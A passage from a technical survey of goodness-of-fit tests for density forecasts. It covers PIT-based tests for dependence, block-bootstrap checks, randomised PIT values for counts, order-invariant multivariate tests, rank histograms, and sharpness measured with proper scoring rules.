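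A large Q(j) can mean that the PIT values are non-uniform, dependent or both. Corradi and Swanson describe two tests by Hong that help distinguish these cases. One is a test of uniformity that remains valid when the values are dependent, and the other is a test of independence that remains valid when they are not uniform.

### Testing pairs without a bandwidth

Kheifets also tests pairs of PIT values, but compares distribution functions instead of densities, so there is no bandwidth to choose. For lag one, the test uses

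V_2n(r_1, r_2) = (1/√(n − 1)) Σ [1{u_t ≤ r_1} 1{u_(t-1) ≤ r_2} − r_1 r_2].

Each term in the sum splits into three parts:

r_2[1{u_t ≤ r_1} − r_1] + r_1[1{u_(t-1) ≤ r_2} − r_2] + [1{u_t ≤ r_1} − r_1][1{u_(t-1) ≤ r_2} − r_2].

The parts with only one indicator measure departures from uniformity, as in the pooled tests. The product measures whether an outcome below one quantile makes an outcome below another more likely in the next period. In value-at-risk terms, the test checks how often losses exceed a limit and whether those losses are independent, for every pair of limits at once, while Christoffersen's test uses a single limit. In the running example, the first two parts average zero and the product averages 1/12 at r_1 = r_2 = 0.5.

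The statistic is either the largest |V_2n| or the integral of its square. Kheifets computes it at several lags and either adds the results or takes the largest. A plot of the statistic against the lag works like a correlogram that also responds to nonlinear dependence. Estimation error affects the test at the usual 1/√n rate, so the critical values come from the parametric bootstrap. But the test can detect misspecification of that order, which Hong and Li's test cannot.

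González-Rivera and Sun (2014), in *Generalized Autocontours*, combine a test of pairs with a simple picture. Plot each u_t against u_(t-1). If the model is correct, the points fill the unit square evenly, and a square of side √α in the lower left corner should contain a share α of them. This square is an autocontour. With known parameters, the share inside it has variance

[α(1 − α) + 2α^(3/2)(1 − √α)]/n.

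The second term arises because each PIT value belongs to two pairs, so points that share a value are dependent even when the PIT values are independent. For α = 0.25 in the running example, the square has side 0.5 and contains a third of the points instead of the expected quarter. With 300 pairs, this excess is about 2.6 standard errors. Combining several squares and lags gives a chi-squared test. The plot shows where the points are too dense or too sparse. If estimation error is not negligible, the analyst has to adjust the variance for it.

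The method grew out of a version for normal scores, which Gonzalez-Rivera and Yoldas (2012) used in *Autocontour-based evaluation of multivariate predictive densities* to evaluate forecasts of several series. For one series, the contours in a plot of z_t against z_(t-1) are circles, and a correct model puts half the points within 1.18 of the origin. Gonzalez-Rivera and Sun (2017), in *Density forecast evaluation in unstable environments*, extended the tests to models that fail only in part of the sample. They compute the statistic over many subsamples and use the largest value or the average, so that good forecasts in the rest of the sample do not offset a short period of bad ones.

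### Correct for a chosen information set

In their tests, Hong and Li, Kheifets, and González-Rivera and Sun all treat dependence between PIT values as evidence against the model. Corradi and Swanson, in the paper cited above (published in 2006), test only the weaker hypothesis that F(y | X_t; θ) is the right distribution of y_t given a chosen X_t, which may leave out relevant history.

One of their examples is the process

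y_t = 0.2 y_(t-1) + 0.2 y_(t-2) + e_t,

with independent standard normal noise. Because all the observations are jointly normal, the distribution of y_t given y_(t-1) alone is normal too. The lag-one autocorrelation is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25, and the variance of y_t is 1.111. Hence y_t given y_(t-1) follows N(0.25 y_(t-1), 1.042). A one-lag autoregression with normal noise is therefore exactly right for anyone who knows only y_(t-1). Its coefficient converges to 0.25, not to the 0.2 in the equation above, because y_(t-1) partly stands in for the missing y_(t-2). Someone who knows both lags would forecast N(0.2 y_(t-1) + 0.2 y_(t-2), 1).

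The PIT values of the one-lag model are uniform given y_(t-1), but they are not independent over time. Their normal scores have an autocorrelation of −0.05 at lag one and 0.19 at lag two. The variance of the pooled curve V_n(r) therefore includes covariances between periods. At r = 0.5 the variance is 0.33, whereas independence would give 0.25. (The fitted model has no intercept, so estimation does not affect the curve at this point.) A test of only the share of PIT values below 0.5, with the usual 5% critical value, would reject the one-lag model about 9% of the time. If the coefficient of y_(t-2) were −0.2, the variance would be below 0.25 and the test would reject too rarely.

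Neither method from the previous section solves this. Bai's transformation requires the model to use all relevant history. The parametric bootstrap simulates series from the one-lag model, where one lag is all the relevant history, so the simulated PIT values are independent. The simulated critical values therefore don't account for the dependence in the PIT values from the actual data.

Corradi and Swanson resample the data instead:

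1. Pair each y_t with its conditioning variables X_t. Draw blocks of l consecutive pairs at random, with replacement, and join them until the new series has n pairs.
2. Refit the model to the new series to get θ*.
3. Compute the largest absolute value, over r, of (1/√n) Σ [1{F(y*_t | X*_t; θ*) ≤ r} − 1{F(y_t | X_t; θ̂) ≤ r}], where the stars mark resampled values.
4. Repeat many times, and reject the model at the 5% level if the original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of these values.

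The blocks preserve the dependence between nearby observations. Step 3 subtracts the observed share of PIT values up to r, not r itself, because the resampled data resemble the original data whether or not the model is right. If the model is wrong, subtracting r would leave the same gap in the resampled statistics as in the original statistic, and the critical value would grow with that gap. The block length must increase with the sample size n, but more slowly than √n.

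Corradi and Swanson apply this method to the pooled PIT values and to Andrews's statistic. The table shows how often each test rejected a one-lag normal autoregression at the 5% level, with blocks of 40 observations. Each cell gives the rates for 500 and for 1,000 observations.

| True process | Pooled PIT values | Andrews's statistic |
|---|---|---|
| One lag, normal noise | 6%, 5% | 7%, 9% |
| Two lags, normal noise | 6%, 6% | 7%, 8% |
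| Two lags, t noise with 5 degrees of freedom | 28%, 58% | 26%, 53% |
| Two lags, t noise with 3 degrees of freedom | 81%, 100% | 77%, 100% |
| Coefficient 0.2, or 0.4 after a positive value | 32%, 59% | 29%, 53% |
| Coefficient 0.2, or 0.6 after a positive value | 90%, 100% | 83%, 99% |

In the first two rows, the one-lag model is correctly specified for its information set, and the rejection rates are fairly close to 5%. Corradi and Swanson call the results preliminary because they ran only 500 simulations per case and 100 bootstrap samples in each.

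The last two rows make the pooled test look better than it is. In those cases the error is in the conditional mean, which pooling can hide. The pooled test rejects here because the true process has a positive average that the fitted model, which has no intercept, cannot match, and this shifts the PIT values towards 1. Adding an intercept would remove much of this evidence. Andrews's statistic would still respond to the way the errors vary with y_(t-1), so it is the safer choice when the conditional mean is in doubt.

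### Whether to reject a model that omits useful history

Corradi and Swanson have a practical reason for not rejecting such a model. An analyst who must include all relevant history first has to determine how many lags to include, usually by testing. Each extra test adds a chance of error, so the final test no longer has its stated size. Their approach makes this search unnecessary. They also argue that rejecting the one-lag model in the example would be misleading, because its assumption of normality is true. Omitting y_(t-2) also makes little difference in that example, since knowing it would reduce the forecast's standard deviation by only 2%.

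The person checking a forecast sometimes lacks some of the information used to make it. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, argues that such an examiner should test whether the forecast matches the distribution of outcomes given the forecast itself and whatever else the examiner knows. Correctness is then defined relative to a stated information set.

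Kheifets takes the opposite view for dynamic models and counts dependence between PIT values as a failure, because controlling it is crucial to the test's power. The one-lag example supports this view. Iterating the one-lag model over two periods implies an autocorrelation of 0.25² = 0.06 between y_t and y_(t-2), but the true value is 0.25. So even for a user who knows only the latest observation, the model gives the wrong distribution two periods ahead, although its distribution for the next period is right. Anyone who simulates the model over several periods will get the wrong joint distribution.

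A narrow enough information set also makes the weaker hypothesis easy to satisfy. With no conditioning variables, the N(0, 4/3) forecast in the running example is correct, although it ignores an obvious pattern in the data. The weaker hypothesis is reasonable for one-step forecasts when the information set is limited for a good reason, such as what the user can observe. For a model meant to describe how the series evolves, dependence in the PIT values should count as a failure. In either case, the analyst should choose the information set before seeing the test result.

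### Comparing the tests

The table lists what each test can detect. "Pairs" means departures from uniformity and independence in two PIT values at the lags tested.

| Test | What it detects | Consistent? | Critical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews | any error in the distribution given X; independent data | yes | parametric bootstrap |
| Delgado and Stute | any error in the distribution given X; independent data | yes | fixed, after a martingale transformation |
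| Bierens and Wang | any error in the distribution given X | yes | simulated for each model |
| Delgado and Vainora | errors that change the cell probabilities; independent data | no | chi-squared |
| Hong and Li | pairs | for pairs only | standard normal |
| Kheifets | pairs | for pairs only | parametric bootstrap |
| González-Rivera and Sun | errors that change the share of pairs in the chosen squares | no | normal or chi-squared |
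| Corradi and Swanson, pooled PIT values | non-uniformity on average | no | block bootstrap |
| Corradi and Swanson, Andrews's statistic | any error in the distribution given the chosen X_t | yes | block bootstrap |

The block bootstrap does not require simulating the model, but this rarely saves much time. Both kinds of bootstrap refit the model to every new sample, and Kheifets found that estimating typical models takes about 50 times as long as simulating them.

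Tests of pairs can miss dependence that involves three or more values. Let u_1 and u_2 be independent and uniform, and let each later u_t be the fractional part of u_(t-1) + u_(t-2). Every u_t is then uniform, and any two values are independent, whatever their lag. Yet any two successive values determine the next one exactly. On this series, a model that forecasts a uniform distribution every time would pass both Hong and Li's test and Kheifets's test for pairs.

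The version of Kheifets's statistic for three or more successive values would detect the pattern, as would Andrews's statistic with both y_(t-1) and y_(t-2) in X_t. According to Bierens, his 2017 paper with Wang extends their test to time series. The extended test covers the entire past by combining statistics for more and more lags, with declining weights. With more lags, however, an ordinary sample has to cover more combinations of values, and Kheifets warns that too many lags may reduce power. Kheifets also found that pairs at one lag, or at five equally weighted lags, already detect many relevant errors in samples of moderate size.

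## Checks for counts and for several series at once

The tests so far apply to one continuous series. Counts and categories, such as the number of trades in a minute or a central bank's decision to raise, hold or cut its interest rate, have distribution functions that jump, so analysts add noise to recover uniform values. A forecast for several series at once, such as the returns on five stock markets, is a joint distribution, and an outcome has no obvious position within it. Analysts often recover uniform values here by reducing each vector to one number. Both adding noise and reducing vectors can hide errors in the model.

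### Why the PIT of a count is not uniform

Suppose the forecast for a count is a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Its distribution function is 0.368 at 0, 0.736 at 1, 0.920 at 2 and 0.981 at 3. The PIT can take only these values and others closer to 1. Even if the forecast is right, the PIT is never below 0.368 and averages 0.65 instead of 0.5. If the Poisson mean changes from period to period, so do the possible PIT values. The distribution of u_t then depends on the past, so the PIT values may not be independent.

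The randomised PIT fills the gaps with noise:

u_t = F_t(y_t − 1) + v_t [F_t(y_t) − F_t(y_t − 1)],

where v_t is an independent uniform draw. In the example, an outcome of 1 gives a value spread evenly between 0.368 and 0.736, and an outcome of 0 gives one between 0 and 0.368. Each count k has its own interval, whose length is exactly the probability of k, and the intervals lie end to end. Under a correct model the density of u_t is therefore 1 everywhere. This holds given any history, so the values are also independent, as in Rosenblatt's theorem.

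Kheifets and Velasco (2012), in *Model Adequacy Checks for Discrete Choice Dynamic Models*, obtain the same transform by adding noise to the count itself and then taking the PIT of the continuous result. They prove that the noise can have any continuous distribution on 0 to 1, because the PIT removes the effect of the distribution's shape. The usual tests for continuous data then apply. But two analysts with the same data and model can reach different conclusions because they drew different noise.

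### Removing the noise

Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009) avoid the random draw in their histogram by spreading each outcome evenly over its interval. Let I_t(u) be the share of the interval that lies below u:

The function I_t(u) equals [u − F_t(y_t − 1)] / [F_t(y_t) − F_t(y_t − 1)] when u is between F_t(y_t − 1) and F_t(y_t), 0 when u is below that interval, and 1 when u is above it.

The average increase in I_t(u) across a bar determines the bar's height. With ten bars, an outcome of 1 in the Poisson example adds 0.27 of an observation to each of the three bars between 0.4 and 0.7, and about 0.1 to each of the two bars next to them.

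The R function *pit*, by Paul and Meyer, draws this histogram. Another R function, documented in *Probability Integral Transform Based Model Assessment Procedure*, adds confidence intervals from a chi-squared test, which assumes that each observation falls into a single bar. Spreading an observation over several bars makes their heights vary less, so these intervals are wider than necessary when the parameters are known.

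Kheifets and Velasco (2018), in *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models*, built a formal test on the same transform. It uses

S_1(u) = (1/√n) Σ [I_t(u) − u],

and a second version uses products of successive values, I_t(u_1) I_(t-1)(u_2) − u_1 u_2, to detect dependence.

The test gains power because I_t(u) is the probability, over the noise, that the randomised PIT is at most u. It therefore has the same mean as the randomised indicator, whether or not the model is right, but a smaller variance. In the Poisson example at u = 0.5, the randomised indicator has variance 0.25. I_t(0.5) equals 1 for an outcome of 0, 0.36 for an outcome of 1 and 0 for anything larger, so its variance is 0.165 and a test at u = 0.5 needs about a third fewer observations. Averaging over M random draws removes a fraction 1 − 1/M of the extra variance.

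The interval widths depend on the model, so the distribution of S_1 does too, even when the parameters are known. Kheifets and Velasco therefore use the parametric bootstrap, which also accounts for estimation error.

The simulations imitate the US Federal Reserve's monthly interest rate decisions, sorted into four categories. In the true process each decision depends on the previous one, but the model being tested omits this dependence. The table shows rejection rates at the 5% level with 100 months of data, for four versions of the model, which use different measures of economic activity.

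| Treatment of the noise | Single values | Successive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 3–5% | 23–34% |
| Average of 50 draws | 8–12% | 84–92% |
| No randomisation | 9–13% | 88–93% |

With only four categories, the intervals are wide, so a single random draw loses most of the evidence. On the actual decisions from 1990 to 2006, the non-randomised test of pairs rejected every model that ignored the previous decision, with p-values of at most 0.003. The version with one random draw gave p-values from 0.08 to 0.80 and would have rejected none of these models.

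The randomised PIT is still useful when a test needs one number per period, because I_t is a curve. Berkowitz's test, for example, needs a normal score for each period.

### Correct forecasts for each series, wrong forecast for both

Suppose two daily returns are each standard normal, with correlation 0.5, and are independent from day to day. An analyst forecasts N(0, 1) for each but treats them as independent of each other. Each forecast is correct on its own, so each series of PIT values is uniform and independent over time, and no test of either series alone can detect that the analyst ignored the correlation.

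But the joint forecast is badly wrong. It gives a 0.25% probability that both returns fall below their 5% quantiles on the same day, when the true probability is 1.2%. For a portfolio split equally between the two assets, losses exceed the forecast's 5% value at risk on 9% of days.

Applying the joint distribution function to the outcome does not give a uniform value. For two independent series it is u_1 u_2, the product of two uniform variables, which is below 0.5 with probability 85%. Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1999) instead applied Rosenblatt's transformation within each period. They factored the joint forecast into a distribution for the first variable and a conditional distribution for the second given the first:

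f(y_1, y_2) = f(y_1) f(y_2 | y_1).

With more variables, the forecast for each one is conditional on all those before it. If the joint forecast is right, the d conditional PIT values in each period are independent and uniform. Diebold, Hahn and Tay stacked the values from all n periods into one series of length nd and checked its histogram and correlograms.

In the example, the analyst assumes independence, so the conditional PIT of the second return is its ordinary PIT, and the stacked histogram is flat. The only evidence that the assumed correlation is wrong is the dependence between the two PIT values from the same day.

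Kheifets tests the stacked series for such dependence with the previous section's test of pairs. With two variables, pairs one step apart in the stack include the two values from the same period, while pairs two steps apart compare each variable with its own previous value. Kheifets tested a model that assumes no dependence on simulated data with 100 periods. When the two series had a correlation of 0.64, the one-step test rejected the model almost 80% of the time. When one series instead had an autoregressive coefficient of 0.9, the two-step test rejected it more than 90% of the time. In each case, the other test of pairs and the pooled test of uniformity rejected the model about 5% of the time.

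Stacking also weakens the evidence, because half of the one-step pairs join the second value of one period to the first value of the next. In the example of the two returns, the normal scores have a correlation of 0.5 within days and 0 between days, so the average over one-step pairs is 0.25.

### The ordering problem

Rosenblatt's objection that the result depends on the order matters more here than for a single series, because the variables within a period have no natural order. With d variables there are d! possible orders, which means 2 for two variables, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Different orders can give different test results for the same forecasts.

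For example, suppose the forecast for two series is standard normal with correlation 0.8, and is correct except that the first series has a true mean of 0.3. If the first series comes first, its normal scores have mean 0.3. The conditional forecast for the second series is then too high by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 on average, so its scores have mean −0.24/0.6 = −0.4. The two errors nearly cancel in the stacked series, whose mean is −0.05. If the second series comes first, its scores have mean 0, the conditional scores of the first series have mean 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the stacked mean is 0.25. With 100 periods, a 5% test that the stacked scores have mean zero rejects the forecast 11% of the time in the first order and 94% in the second.

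Dovern and Manner (2020), in *Order-invariant tests for proper calibration of multivariate density forecasts*, measured how much an analyst could affect the test result by choosing which order of the variables to report. When they always chose the order least favourable to a correct forecast, a nominal 5% test rejected it about 10% of the time with two variables and more than 50% with six. The test almost never rejected it when they chose the most favourable order.

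Kheifets also compared orders and saw little difference in power. In those simulations, however, both series had the same heavy tails, so neither order made the errors cancel. Two orders with similar average power can still give different test results on a given data set.

### Products and ratios

Stacking treats the PIT values from one period as separate observations. Clements and Smith (2000) instead multiplied the values from each period together. Dovern and Manner (2016), in *Order Invariant Evaluation of Multivariate Density Forecasts*, explain that the aim was more power to detect a wrong correlation. The product of two independent uniform values is at most p with probability p(1 − log p). Applying this function to the observed product for two variables gives one uniform value per period, which any of the usual tests can check.

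The product cannot distinguish values of 0.3 and 0.3 from values of 0.9 and 0.1, since both give 0.09. Clements and Smith (2002) proposed using the ratio of the two values instead when the true correlation is higher than the forecast correlation. But an analyst seldom knows in advance whether the forecast correlation is too high or too low.

Ko and Park (2013) subtracted 0.5 from each value before multiplying, so that the product is positive when both outcomes fall on the same side of their medians. For the two returns above, this happens on two-thirds of days instead of the half expected under a correct forecast, a difference of more than three standard errors over 100 days. The centred product also misses some errors. If the two values are independent, with one uniform and the other having a density that rises in a straight line, the product has exactly the distribution it should have under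 a correct forecast.

All three methods depend on the order of the variables. Ziegel and Gneiting, in *Copula Calibration* (2013), avoid this by starting from the joint distribution function evaluated at the outcome, which is the same in every order. This value is not uniform, so they then apply the distribution function it would have if the forecast were right. Dovern and Manner point out that this function has a closed form only in special cases, so an analyst usually has to simulate it.

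### Dovern and Manner's order-invariant tests

Dovern and Manner start from the sum of the squared normal scores in each period,

Z²_t = Σ [Φ⁻¹(u_(i|1,…,i−1))]²,

where u_(i|1,…,i−1) is the PIT of variable i given those before it. Under a correct forecast, Z² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. If the forecast is jointly normal, Z² equals (y − μ)′Σ⁻¹(y − μ), the squared distance of the outcome from the forecast mean μ, scaled by the forecast covariance matrix Σ, which does not depend on the order. In the example with the shifted mean, the squared mean scores add up to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 in one order and 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 in the other.

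For other distributions Z² can depend on the order, so they propose two statistics that never do:

- Z²\* adds up the squared scores of every variable given every possible subset of the others. This takes d × 2^(d−1) terms, or 80 for five variables and 5,120 for ten.
- Z²† uses only the score of each variable given all the others, which takes d terms.

The terms in these sums depend on one another, so the sums do not have a chi-squared distribution. For normal forecasts, they follow the known distribution of a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. For other forecasts, the analyst simulates many outcomes from the forecast, computes the statistic for each, and finds where the statistic for the actual outcome falls among them. If the forecast is correct, this position is uniformly distributed, which Dovern and Manner test with a four-term version of Neyman's smooth test.

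The table shows rejection rates at the 5% level for 200 forecasts of four variables. The forecast is always normal with variances of 1 and correlations of 0.5, and it has no estimated parameters.

| Truth | Stacked | Product | Centred product | Z² | Z²\* | Z²† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as forecast | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviations of 1.1 | 86% | 44% | 49% | 89% | 88% | 82% |
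| Correlations of 0.4 | 38% | 11% | 20% | 43% | 51% | 69% |
| t distribution, 8 degrees of freedom | 56% | 25% | 41% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| GARCH volatility | 49% | 32% | 29% | 62% | 62% | 55% |

The product is poor at detecting even a wrong correlation, the error it was meant to detect. Z²† detects this error best because it conditions each variable on all the others, which makes the most use of the forecast correlation. With two variables, if the forecast correlation is 0.5 but the true correlation is 0.4, the average of Z² rises from 2 to 2.13 and that of Z²† from 2 to 2.27. Dovern and Manner recommend using Z²\* and Z²† together.

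These statistics discard the signs of the scores, so they cannot show whether forecasts are too high or too low. They are also less sensitive when the forecast treats the variables as independent, because conditioning then changes nothing and all three statistics are the same up to a constant factor. For the two returns with a true correlation of 0.5, the mean of Z² stays at 2 while its variance rises from 4 to 5. The centred product shows the ignored correlation more directly.

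Estimated parameters and omitted dynamics affect these tests too. Dovern and Manner adjust the covariance matrix in Neyman's test to account for both. In simulations with 200 forecasts and two to six variables, the unadjusted tests rejected correct forecasts 9% to 26% of the time, and the adjusted ones 4% to 7%. The adjustment also reduces power. For four variables and a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, it lowered the rejection rate of Z²\* from 97% to 35%.

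They applied the tests to weekly returns on the American, Japanese, British, Australian and German stock markets, in eight four-year periods from 1987 to 2018. One model combined GARCH volatility, t-distributed noise and changing correlations. For 2011–2014, its p-value ranged from 0.001 to 0.82 in the stacked test and from 0.005 to 0.999 in the product test, depending on which of the 120 possible orders of the five markets was used. The order-invariant tests gave single p-values of 0.88 and 0.21. After a correction for testing eight periods, the order-invariant tests rejected this model only for 2003–2006. Almost all tests rejected a simpler model with normal noise in every period except 2011–2014.

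### Multivariate rank histograms

Weather centres usually issue an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes, instead of a distribution function. For a single variable, the rank of the actual outcome among the ensemble members is used in place of the PIT. Vectors have no natural ranking, so forecasters reduce each one to a number with a pre-rank function. They then rank the outcome's number among those of the members and draw a histogram of the ranks over many forecasts. If the outcome is statistically indistinguishable from the members, the histogram is flat for any pre-rank function, apart from sampling noise.

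Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, compared several functions on 10,000 simulated forecasts of ten variables, each with 20 ensemble members. They introduced errors in the mean, the variance and the correlations, one at a time.

| Number computed for each vector | What its histogram can hide |
|---|---|
| Count of vectors that are no larger in any component | errors in the variance |
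| Average rank over the components | errors in the variance |
| Band depth, a measure of how central the vector is | whether the mean is too high or too low |
| Energy score, a measure of distance from the ensemble | the type of error, since the shape is almost always the same |
| Mean of the components | most of the effect of wrong variances and correlations |
| Variance of the components | errors in the mean |
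| Similarity of neighbouring components, relative to their variance | errors in the mean and the variance |

The first function also fails when there are many variables. With ten independent components, the probability that one vector is below another in every component is 1/1,024. At least 98% of the time, none of the 20 members is below the outcome in every component. Most vectors therefore tie, and since forecasters break ties at random, the histogram is nearly flat even when the forecast is wrong.

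The energy score gives powerful tests but uninformative histograms. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend several simple functions, each aimed at one feature of the forecast. These features are not entirely separable, because strongly correlated components have similar values, which also makes the variance within the vector small. Because forecasters can choose the function, they may again be tempted to report only a favourable result, unless they choose in advance and adjust for the number of tests.

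Even a varied set of functions can miss an error that none of them targets. Allen and colleagues simulated weather maps on a 30 by 30 grid and stretched the pattern of correlations by a quarter in one direction, in either the forecasts or the outcomes. The average rank, the band depth and the functions for the mean, variance and dependence all missed the error. A function that compares the variation in different directions detected it clearly.

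## Why some wrong forecasts pass the checks

If a forecast uses only the series' own past and its PIT values are independent and uniform, the forecast must be correct, by the converse of Rosenblatt's theorem. Most forecasters also use other information, such as satellite measurements in weather forecasting or surveys in economics. Their forecasts can be wrong every time and still pass every test of uniformity and independence, however many periods the analyst observes.

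### Rank histograms and Hamill's example

Meteorologists encountered this problem with the rank histogram, which for a single variable replaces the outcome's PIT value with its rank among the ensemble members. With 20 members there are 21 possible ranks, from below every member to above every member, and each should occur about 4.8% of the time if the ensemble is reliable. Forecasters read the shape as they would a PIT histogram's, so a U-shape suggests that the ensemble is too narrow.

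Three groups of meteorologists independently proposed the rank histogram in 1996 and 1997. Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that unreliable ensembles can also produce a flat histogram. His example combined forecasts that were too high, too low and too wide. Gneiting and colleagues restated it with a chief forecaster who assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. The true distribution is N(μ_t, 1), where μ_t changes from day to day. All three students know μ_t, but each makes a different mistake.

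| Student's forecast | PIT values below 0.05 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ_t + 0.5, 1), too high | 12.6% | 45% | 1.6% |
| N(μ_t − 0.5, 1), too low | 1.6% | 45% | 12.6% |
| N(μ_t, 1.69), too wide | 1.6% | 62% | 1.6% |
| All three together | 5.3% | 51% | 5.3% |

The errors nearly cancel, so for every p, the share of PIT values below p differs from p by at most 0.0032. A gap of that size reaches the 5% critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test only when there are about 180,000 forecasts.

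Hamill also warned that a U-shape need not mean that the ensemble is too narrow. Suppose the forecast is N(μ_t + 1, 1) half the time and N(μ_t − 1, 1) the other half. About 13% of PIT values then fall below 0.05 and another 13% above 0.95. An analyst would normally widen the forecasts in response, even though only their centres are wrong.

### The climatological and unfocused forecasters

Gneiting and colleagues used the same set-up to compare several forecasters. In each period, μ_t follows N(0, 1) and the outcome, given μ_t, follows N(μ_t, 1). The draws are independent over time. μ_t stands for everything anyone could know in advance, so the ideal forecaster issues N(μ_t, 1).

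The climatological forecaster ignores μ_t and always issues N(0, 2). This is the long-run distribution of the outcomes, with variance 1 from μ_t and 1 from the noise, so the PIT values are uniform. In the running example of an autoregression, the same kind of forecast left dependence in the PIT values. Here the outcomes are independent over time, so the PIT values are too. N(0, 2) is the correct distribution for someone who has seen only past outcomes.

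The unfocused forecaster knows μ_t but mixes the true distribution with a shifted copy of it:

½ N(μ_t, 1) + ½ N(μ_t + τ_t, 1),

where τ_t is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of everything else. This forecast is wrong on every occasion. Its centre is half a unit too high or too low, and its variance is 1.25 instead of 1. The PIT values are nevertheless exactly uniform.

To prove this, measure everything relative to μ_t. The forecast distribution function is H₊(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] when τ_t = 1 and H₋(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)] when τ_t = −1. Substituting x + 1 for x in the formula for H₊ gives H₊(x + 1) = H₋(x). So if a is the p-quantile of H₋, the p-quantile of H₊ is exactly a + 1, for every p. The outcome falls below the forecast's p-quantile with probability Φ(a) when τ_t = −1 and Φ(a + 1) when τ_t = 1. On average, this probability is

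½[Φ(a) + Φ(a + 1)] = H₋(a) = p.

At the median, for example, a is −0.5 and the two probabilities are 31% and 69%. The calculation holds for every value of μ_t and every history, so the PIT values are also independent over time. Even a test that conditions on μ_t would miss the error, because detecting it also requires taking τ_t into account.

The unfocused forecast always has the same shape around its centre, μ_t + τ_t/2, and in the long run the outcomes scatter around that centre with exactly the same shape, so the PIT values are uniform. The same is true of any point forecast if the forecaster surrounds it with the long-run distribution of its own errors. If those errors are independent over time, so are the PIT values. The checks therefore show whether the stated uncertainty matches the errors, but not whether the forecaster could have avoided some of them.

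A forecaster who overreacts to the available information can pass for the same reason. Suppose the forecast is centred on 2μ_t instead of μ_t. The error has variance 2, so the forecast N(2μ_t, 2) has uniform PIT values. When μ_t is 2, this forecaster issues N(4, 2) although the true distribution is N(2, 1), and the outcome usually falls below 4.

Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, find this pattern in idealized experiments with ensembles whose members vary too much over the long run, and show that it is plausible in operational weather forecasts. Weather centres also compare the average variance within the ensemble with the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. Both equal 2 in the example, so this comparison does not reveal the error either. Dirkson and Buehner warn that adjusting an ensemble to improve these two diagnostics can make its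 forecasts worse. They propose comparing the members with the truth on long-run mean, long-run variance and correlation. In the example, each member has a long-run variance of 6, compared with 2 for the truth. Two members have a correlation of 0.67 with each other, but only 0.58 with the truth.

### Sharpness and proper scoring rules

Gneiting and colleagues proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, regardless of the outcomes, and is measured by the width of prediction intervals. In their simulation of 10,000 periods, all four PIT histograms were essentially flat, but the forecasts differed in sharpness.

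| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

The last two columns show average penalties, so lower is better. (The log score here is −log f_t(y_t), with the opposite sign to the earlier definition.) The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

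CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast distribution function with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. It has the same unit as the observations and equals the absolute error for a point forecast. It is less sensitive than the log score to a single outcome that was very unlikely under the forecast.

Both scores are strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. A narrow forecast in the wrong place scores badly, as does a forecast that is too wide because it ignores available information. A proper score therefore measures calibration and sharpness together.

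Comparing sharpness needs care because a forecaster with uniform PIT values can be sharper than the ideal one. In an example from Gneiting and colleagues, the true distribution alternates between N(0, 1) on volatile days and N(0, 0.0625) on calm days. The forecast for volatile days is an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.25), and the forecast for calm days is the same mixture scaled by one half. If x is the p-quantile of the volatile-day mixture, the true probabilities of falling below the forecast p-quantile are Φ(x) on volatile days and Φ(2x) on calm days. These average exactly p, so the PIT values are uniform over the two kinds of day combined. The forecast variances are 0.625 and 0.156, which average 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions. The forecasts are sharper on average because they understate the variance on volatile days by more than they overstate it on calm days.

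Tsyplakov showed in 2011 that no auto-calibrated forecast can be sharper than the ideal forecast from the same information. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, among all occasions on which the forecaster issues a given distribution F, the outcomes follow F. Let S(F, y) be a proper score for which higher is better, and let S(F, F) be its expected value when the outcome follows F. S(F, F) depends only on the forecast and measures its sharpness. Under auto-calibration, it is also the expected score given the forecast, so the expected score over all occasions equals the expected sharpness. The ideal forecast has the highest expected score among all forecasts from the same information, so it is also the sharpest auto-calibrated one.

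The variance of an auto-calibrated forecast equals, on average, the variance that remains in the outcome once the forecast is known. On average, this can't be smaller than the variance that remains once all the information is known. In the simulation, the forecast variance is 2 for the climatological forecaster and 1 for the ideal one.

### Mitchell and Wallis's reply

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts: forecast combinations, model mixtures, calibration and sharpness*, argued that the example was too unrealistic to show that existing checks are inadequate. Economic series depend on their own past, but the outcomes in the example do not, which leaves no dependence for tests of independence to detect. Mitchell and Wallis reserve the term "complete calibration" for PIT values that are both uniform and independent. Established methods distinguished between the forecasters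 in their more realistic example, and Mitchell and Wallis concluded that no separate criterion of sharpness was necessary.

Their reply is convincing for the climatological forecaster. Suppose μ_t follows a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and still has variance 1. The forecast N(0, 2) still has uniform PIT values, but their normal scores now have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.45. With 100 observations, the autocorrelation term in Berkowitz's statistic would be about 23, above the critical value of 7.81. The overreacting forecast N(2μ_t, 2) produces the same autocorrelation, so the test would detect it too.

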